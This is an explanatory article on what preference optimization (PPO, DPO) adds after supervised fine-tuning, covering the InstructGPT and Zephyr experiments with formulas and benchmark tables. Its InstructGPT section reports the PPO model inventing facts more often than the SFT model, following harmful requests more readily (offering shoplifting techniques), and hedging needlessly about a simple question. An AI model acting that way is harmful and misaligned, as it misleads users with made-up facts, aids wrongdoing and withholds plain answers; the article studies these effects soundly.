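# What preference optimization adds after supervised fine-tuning in language model training

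## What supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization train a model to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train chat models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The later stages are called post-training. Post-training has usually started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers, and continued with preference optimization, in which they train it on comparisons between answers.

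The recipe became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Newer pipelines often add more stages. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and rewards only a correct one. Still, a typical chat model has gone through both imitation and comparison, and nobody can tell from the finished model which stage produced which habit. Separating the stages' effects requires measuring the same model before and after the second stage, and interpreting the results requires some knowledge of what each stage optimizes.

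### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Given "How do I clean my car?", it may well produce another question, since questions on the web often come in lists. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which is to predict the next token of a webpage rather than to follow a user's instructions.

SFT keeps the next-token training and changes the text. The developers assemble a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of prompts $x$ with answers $y$, written by people or by another model, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable:

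$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{C}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.9, the answer's log-probability rises to −0.43.

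This objective gives every token of the example answer the same weight, whether it is the key fact or a comma. It also includes no bad answers. Other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at one, and the data doesn't distinguish those that are nearly as good from those that are terrible. So a model that imitates well also picks up whatever is wrong with the examples. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a chat model that the company Hugging Face trained on a large set of machine-written dialogues. The first SFT model got capital letters wrong and opened replies with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car, so the team had to repair and filter the data.

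### Preference pairs and the reward model

Comparisons supply the bad answers that demonstrations lack. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, and a human or machine judge marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. They also explain why a model should select among the things it can say. For example, it should be able to describe a misconception that half of all people hold, but it shouldn't assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

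The older way to use the pairs goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually make it from the SFT model by replacing the last layer. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

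$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. The reward model's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the choices the judges really made:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers their labelers wrote have an average score of 0.

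### Reward minus a penalty, and how PPO pursues it

With a reward model in place, the obvious plan is to train the language model until its answers score as high as possible. That plan has a known weakness. The reward model has seen comparisons between answers of a certain kind, typically from the SFT model, and its scores become guesses for text unlike that. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model itself:

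$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the trained model produces, where the ratio is how many times likelier an answer has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 2 and is now about 150 times as likely as under the reference model, its log-ratio is 5. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. The penalty keeps the model where the scores are reliable. It also preserves some variety, since the model could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer for each prompt.

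Text consists of discrete tokens, so one can't simply differentiate the score with respect to the parameters. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning, mostly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In InstructGPT's version, each round begins with the current model writing answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the KL penalty is subtracted at each token. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect from a given point in the text. The advantage $\hat A_t$ of token $t$ is the reward received minus that estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, and then the updated model writes new answers.

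What makes the method "proximal" is a cap on each round's change. With $\rho_t$ for a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes any gain from making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the round. Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though one task accounts for the negative figure. Those tests used small networks to control robots, so the numbers don't carry over to text.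 The algorithm itself did carry over, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative, still describes PPO by its clipped ratio and learned value function. PPO needs a complicated setup. InstructGPT's involves four networks (the trained model, the reference, the reward model and the value function) and newly generated text in every round.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

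Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of most of this. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the penalized objective, which is that its best possible solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the equation can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss yields a loss for the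 language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The average runs over the preference pairs, and $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer.

Training now needs only a fixed file of answer pairs. For each pair, the program computes the log-probability of both answers under each of the two models, calculates the loss from these four values, and updates the model being trained.

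The loss rewards a larger margin, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, all multiplied by β. Tunstall and colleagues used β = 0.1.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2. In the middle row, the chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as before and the rejected one has dropped to a twentieth of its old probability, which is the desired result. The bottom row has the same loss as the middle row, even though the chosen answer has fallen to 37% of its old probability and the rejected one to about a four-hundredth.

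The size of each update also depends on the margin, because the gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.62 at a margin of −0.5, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so long answers can build up large margins from tiny changes per token. Length-normalized DPO, the variant in Tülu 3, divides the sum by the number of tokens.

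The case in the bottom row occurs in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and finds that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability these answers lose must go to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines where it goes, using single prompts with one-token answers. With "Yes" chosen over "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs, and harmless variants such as "yes" took its place. With "No" chosen over "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. In a more realistic test, DPO intended to strengthen refusals of unsafe requests cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

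Razin and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals. Their one-token cases isolate the mechanism but don't predict how an ordinary DPO run will behave. They do show that DPO isn't simply SFT on the good answer plus a push against the bad one, because SFT raises the probability of the answer it trains on, while DPO guarantees only a gap between the two answers' probabilities.

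### On-policy and off-policy answers

The source of the answers in the pairs also matters. Answers are on-policy if they come from the model in training or its own SFT checkpoint, and off-policy if other models wrote them. PPO is on-policy by design. If an odd answer gains probability during training, it will eventually be sampled and scored, so the error can be corrected, at least if the reward model scores it correctly. DPO has no such check. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer absent from the data gets no preference signal. Its probability can still change, as that of "Yes" did in OLMo-1B, because all answers share the network's parameters.

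Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with pairs sampled from the SFT model. They expected that people would want to reuse public datasets, though, and when the model behind a dataset isn't available, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers so that it resembles the source of the data more closely. Zephyr's pairs are off-policy because they come from a pool of other chat models. Lambert and colleagues mixed the two sources, and their on-policy pairs contain one answer from the SFT model and one from a different model. On the same prompts, data that included on-policy answers gave a better benchmark average after DPO than purely off-policy data. Even the SFT model's own answers become slightly off-policy during training, because each update moves the model being trained away from the SFT checkpoint.

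### The benchmarks

Comparisons of models before and after preference optimization use a fairly small set of tests. These tests differ mainly in whether a language model judges the answers or a fixed answer key or program does.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 single prompts, mostly requests for help | LLM judge: GPT-4 picks between the answer and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model; the score is the share of wins |
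| AlpacaEval 2 | The same format against a stronger baseline | LLM judge; one variant of the win rate controls for length |
| MT-Bench | Questions with a follow-up, in eight areas from writing to math | LLM judge: GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 |
| MMLU | Exam questions across many academic subjects | Fixed answers, multiple choice |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | Fixed answers in the multiple-choice form; human raters for InstructGPT |
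| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems | Fixed answers |
| MATH | Competition math problems | Fixed answers |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | Tests run the code |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" | A program checks |
| TydiQA | Questions in a range of languages | Fixed reference answers |

Scores from the two AlpacaEval versions can't be compared directly. Zephyr wins 90.6% of comparisons on version 1 and the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wins 34.5% on version 2, but the difference in baselines alone could explain that gap. As a judge, GPT-4 also tends to favor wordy answers and models trained on its own output, as Tunstall and colleagues concede.

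Scoring against fixed answers avoids the need for a judge, but a model can still score poorly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their comparison tables come from models that didn't follow the required answer format or fell into repetition. A preference stage that improves formatting could therefore raise a math score without making the model better at math.

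### What a stage ablation can show

Developers usually measure what preference optimization adds with a stage ablation, which compares a training pipeline with and without one stage. In the simplest form, they evaluate the SFT checkpoint, apply DPO or PPO to it, and evaluate again with the same prompts and settings. Both models have the same training up to that checkpoint, so the difference between their scores comes from preference optimization.

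But a second stage also trains the model for longer, usually on new prompts, and on new answers that often come from stronger models than those behind the SFT data. Zephyr's second stage, for example, used 64,000 prompts with answers from a pool of chat models, and GPT-4 chose the best. Any of these changes might improve a model even if training didn't use comparisons between answers. If the chosen answers are better than the old examples, imitating them could be enough to improve the model.

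A second control is therefore needed, which continues SFT on the chosen answers from the same SFT checkpoint. Tunstall and colleagues trained one copy of their model for an epoch (one pass through the data) of DPO on the pairs and another copy for an epoch of SFT on the top-ranked answers. Both copies see the same prompts and the same good answers, but only the DPO copy gets the rejected answers and a loss that uses them, which is the part that should be called preference optimization. The comparison must also include the original SFT model, because further SFT can make a model worse, and DPO would then beat the extra-SFT copy without having improved on the starting point.

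Few developers run the second control, and single runs are noisy. Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT stage with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. At 8 billion parameters, five runs averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 over the benchmark suite, so a one-point gain at that size exceeds the variation between seeds. At 70 billion, three runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They also chose their preference data by the average score it produced on the development benchmarks, then reported the gain from SFT to DPO on those same benchmarks, which tends to inflate the result. For this reason, they held out a separate set of benchmarks during development.

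## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning from human rankings after supervised fine-tuning

Researchers had already used human comparisons to train language models for single tasks, such as summarizing text. With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to almost anything its customers typed in. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters at each stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced them as the new default models in its API, the service through which customers run its models. InstructGPT was the first use of the two-stage recipe on such a wide range of requests. People did most of the judging, whereas later teams rely mainly on LLM judges.

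### Three steps and three sets of prompts

The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers wrote, then trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of several model answers to each prompt. Finally, they ran PPO on another set of prompts, with no new human labels.

| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
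| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try an earlier version of InstructGPT trained only with SFT. About 46% asked for a piece of writing (such as a short story), 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English. The team split the prompts by user, so no customer's prompts were in both the training and test sets.

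The mix of prompts changes between training stages. Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the SFT set, while customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of PPO's. The main human evaluation also used customers' prompts, so PPO trained the model on the kind of prompt used in the test. That alone could account for some of PPO's gain.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It used a screening test and favored applicants who largely agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and who wrote good replies to delicate prompts. Of the 19 labelers who answered a demographic survey, most were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

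A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Treating all pairs from one prompt as a single training example prevented this overfitting. The team used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

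The choice of SFT checkpoint matters because PPO is compared against it. The team trained for 16 epochs, although the models overfitted after the first, as measured on held-out demonstrations. Further epochs still improved both reward-model scores and people's ratings, so the team picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. The rankings therefore had a small influence on the SFT baseline through the reward model, which probably made it stronger than a checkpoint chosen by its loss would have been.

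However, PPO started from a separate SFT run of two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so the comparison doesn't strictly isolate the effect of PPO. The difference may not matter, because the team tried several starting models and judged that PPO's results weren't very sensitive to the choice.

PPO then ran for 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), far more than the 4.9 for SFT but far less than the 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

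### Which answers the labelers preferred

The best-known result is that labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons. These figures measure the whole pipeline, including SFT. They also depend on how GPT-3 is prompted. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 used the better prefix.

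To measure what PPO added, we need to compare InstructGPT with an SFT model of the same size. At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). In all these results, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx, a variant that also trains on some pretraining text during PPO. Labelers liked it about as much as plain PPO.

The evidence is less direct at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues plot those win rates without printing the numbers, and they compare every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The smaller PPO and SFT models are therefore compared only indirectly, through their win rates against that larger model. At each size, GPT-3 does worst, GPT-3 with the prefix does better, SFT does better still, and PPO does best.

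The win rates support the conclusion that each stage clearly improved the model by the labelers' standards. But the difference between 85% and 73% doesn't measure SFT's contribution, because the win rates don't fit on a single scale. InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with the prefix, even though labelers also rated the SFT model above GPT-3 with the prefix.

The quality of the SFT data mattered too. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 examples, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score automatically, while customers mostly wanted open-ended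 writing and ideas.

Since the Playground prompts were meant for an instruction-following model, they may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

PPO could also have taught the models to please 40 particular people. To check this, OpenAI hired more labelers from the same two companies. These labelers had taken no screening test and produced no training data. They ranked the models in a similar order and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. In another test, the team divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group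 left out. The drop is small, and 72.4% is about the rate at which labelers agree with each other.

### Truthfulness, invented facts and toxicity

The paper's summary compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 on these measures. Adding the SFT model changes the picture considerably, as the automatic scores at 175 billion parameters show:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
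| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

On TruthfulQA, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. "I have no comment", for instance, counts as true but not as informative. After PPO, nearly all of the true answers were also informative. The smaller models followed the same pattern, with the share of true and informative answers rising from 27% after SFT to 52% after PPO at 1.3 billion parameters, and from 25% to 57% at 6 billion.

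The size of this gain is doubtful because specially trained models did the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that two of TruthfulQA's creators told them the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains. Based on human ratings, they call the improvement over GPT-3 small but significant. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but they changed this to "more often" in the conference version. A table in OpenAI's announcement lists TruthfulQA scores of 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% for SFT and 41.3% for InstructGPT. All of these sources report an improvement over GPT-3, and where they include the SFT model, the gain in truthful and informative answers comes almost entirely from PPO.

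Invented facts, by contrast, were more common after PPO than after SFT alone. Labelers looked for them in closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a given text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. OpenAI's table, which combines the three model sizes, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. SFT produced the whole improvement over GPT-3, and InstructGPT, which had also gone through PPO, invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of 21% for InstructGPT with 41% for GPT-3 doesn't show this increase because it leaves out the SFT model.

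OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. Length could be one reason. The median answer that labelers wrote was 18 tokens long for their own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts, and a model that imitates such short answers has few opportunities to make something up. The labeling instructions could be another reason, since labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness while producing training data, and the order changed only for the final evaluations.

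In the toxicity test, the models continued 5,000 sentence openings from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic tool, the Perspective API, rated the results. With no instruction, the PPO model's toxicity was close to GPT-3's and slightly above the SFT model's. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the PPO model scored 0.427, far above the SFT model's 0.256. PPO made the model follow requests more closely, including harmful ones. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered several techniques, while GPT-3 listed more questions.

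Human raters also found the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate text. If so, its low toxicity rating is weak evidence that it learned to avoid toxic language.

### The alignment tax, and how PPO-ptx reduces it

PPO on customers' prompts made the models worse on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of capability that comes with training for human preferences. They worry that developers will avoid alignment methods that greatly reduce capability and use more capable models that don't follow people's intentions.

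The next table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples before each question. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP contain questions about a passage, and their F1 scores measure how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
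| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP, which requires some arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, judging whether a conclusion follows (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The paper measures the alignment tax relative to GPT-3, so the tax includes losses from SFT as well as PPO. On SQuADv2, the score fell about 4 points under SFT and about 14 more under PPO. QuAC and DROP scores rose a little under SFT, then fell by 12.8 and 8.1 points under PPO. On HellaSwag, SFT caused the whole loss and PPO recovered some of it. The share of the loss due to each stage also depends on the prompt format. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 under SFT and then to 13.1 under PPO, so most of that loss came from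 SFT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, also attributes part of the tax to SFT, which it says narrows the range of a model's outputs.

To reduce the losses, the team kept training on GPT-3's original data during PPO. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, adds one term to the penalized objective that PPO maximizes:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

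Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and its log-probability is the ordinary next-token objective. For each small batch, the program computes one gradient from PPO and another from pretraining passages, multiplies the second by γ = 27.8, and adds the two before updating the model. The team used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time.

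With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx matched or exceeded GPT-3 on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, and recovered about three quarters of the performance lost on DROP and translation. Without worked examples it did less well, scoring 59.9 on SQuADv2, against GPT-3's 64.3, and only 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5.

Training on the pretraining text also brought back some of GPT-3's behavior. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true and informative answers fell from 52% with plain PPO to 29% with PPO-ptx, almost back to the SFT level. Winogender, a test of gender bias, measures how evenly a model divides its probability between "he" and "she", with 1 for an even split. At 175 billion parameters, the score was 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.503 for SFT, 0.618 for PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. The PPO-ptx score was nearly the same as GPT-3's and better than SFT's, but Ouyang and colleagues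 warn that the method could also bring back undesirable behavior from the pretraining data.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which seems simpler, did not fully reverse the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, and it lowered the reward a lot. The team tested this at 1.3 billion parameters, with GPT-3 as the reference and β as high as 2, 100 times the normal value. At the same size, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on both benchmarks, and at least one such setting did so with little drop in reward.

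Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is critical. A plausible explanation is that the KL penalty compares the models only on answers to the prompts used in PPO. Questions about a given passage made up 2.6% of customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset, and the mix for PPO was similar. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on stories and lists of ideas while its reading comprehension gets worse, because the same parameters serve both. Pretraining text is much more varied, so training on it can counteract changes that barely affect the penalty.

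Later work found the same conflict. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) follows a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense performance rose and then fell. Simple remedies such as stopping early reduced the tax but also the reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) treats the tax as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. Its method merges each gradient with the parameter changes from SFT. Research on the problem continues with *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning: Mitigating the Alignment Tax via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026). All the InstructGPT figures come from PPO, but the Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 models provide before-and-after benchmarks for DPO.

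### One company's prompts and one group's preferences

InstructGPT's win rates were measured on requests from one company's customers in the early 2020s. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group toward the employees' own networks. The labelers saw only the text of each prompt, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

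A more serious limitation is that the same labelers supplied the rankings behind the reward and judged the results. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, answered their questions and selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers. Usually only one person labeled each comparison. The 73.4% win rate therefore shows that PPO moved the model toward what this group liked, as intended. It is weaker evidence that the answers were better by any outside standard, especially since invented facts increased. The held-out labelers' judgments rule out a narrow fit to 40 individuals, but not a preference that both groups share.

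InstructGPT tended to hedge. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers favored hedged answers because their instructions told them to reward humility about uncertain facts, and that the reward model learned this preference.

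The experiment also has no control model trained with further SFT on the top-ranked answers or on new demonstrations for customers' prompts, so imitation alone might have produced part of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues list imitating a subset of the comparison data as one of the simpler methods that others could try.

Finally, these 2022 models learned from a small set of mostly very short answers during SFT, which left a lot for PPO to improve. A model that has already imitated a large collection of long, careful answers may gain less from the second stage, so the 73.4% shouldn't be used as an estimate for newer systems. It also doesn't describe the models OpenAI's customers were using at the time, which the company had trained on the same feedback with a slightly different method.

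## Zephyr: contrasting two answers against imitating the better one

The InstructGPT experiment couldn't show whether its gains came from learning from comparisons or just from seeing more good answers. Zephyr included a control for this. Tunstall and colleagues wanted to train a small chat model without human labels, so language models wrote the example answers and GPT-4 compared them. They started from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT they used about 200,000 dialogues filtered from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo generated on 30 topics. They then ran DPO on preference pairs from a separate dataset, UltraFeedback. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

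### Where the preference pairs came from

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and 10,000 from UltraChat. The rest included academic language tasks and questions meant to test truthfulness. Some of these questions came from TruthfulQA, so the TruthfulQA scores of models trained on this data are hard to trust.

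Each prompt went to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, and each model wrote one answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, and it included models of different sizes from the same family so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, with a description of what each score meant, and had to give reasons for its scores.

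To make each pair, Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer. If the four averages were 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, the two answers could differ by as little as 0.25 points or as much as 3. The team picked the rejected answer at random, rather than always using the worst one, because they wanted harder and more varied comparisons.

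GPT-4's ratings are a rough substitute for human judgment. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other. Random guessing would give 33%, because ties were allowed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates new preference data from UltraFeedback's prompts and reports that this data trains better models than the original pairs do.

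### Four ways to train the same model

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways. Each stage in the table lasted one epoch, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% ± 1.6 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% ± 1.2 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% ± 1.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% ± 1.2 |

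The third row controls for new prompts and better answers. Imitating the top-rated answers lowered MT-Bench by 0.45 and the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 points, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised MT-Bench by 0.36. This is good evidence that DPO's gain came from contrasting the answers. Tunstall and colleagues report a clear loss from the extra SFT in their table, although they write that it made no difference to performance.

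On AlpacaEval, DPO beat plain SFT by only 0.4 points, or about three of the 805 prompts, which is well within the standard errors. It beat the model with extra SFT by 7.5 points, but nearly all of that gap arose because the extra SFT lowered that model's score. The evidence that one epoch of DPO improved the model therefore rests on MT-Bench, which has only 160 questions, and the team reports no standard errors for it.

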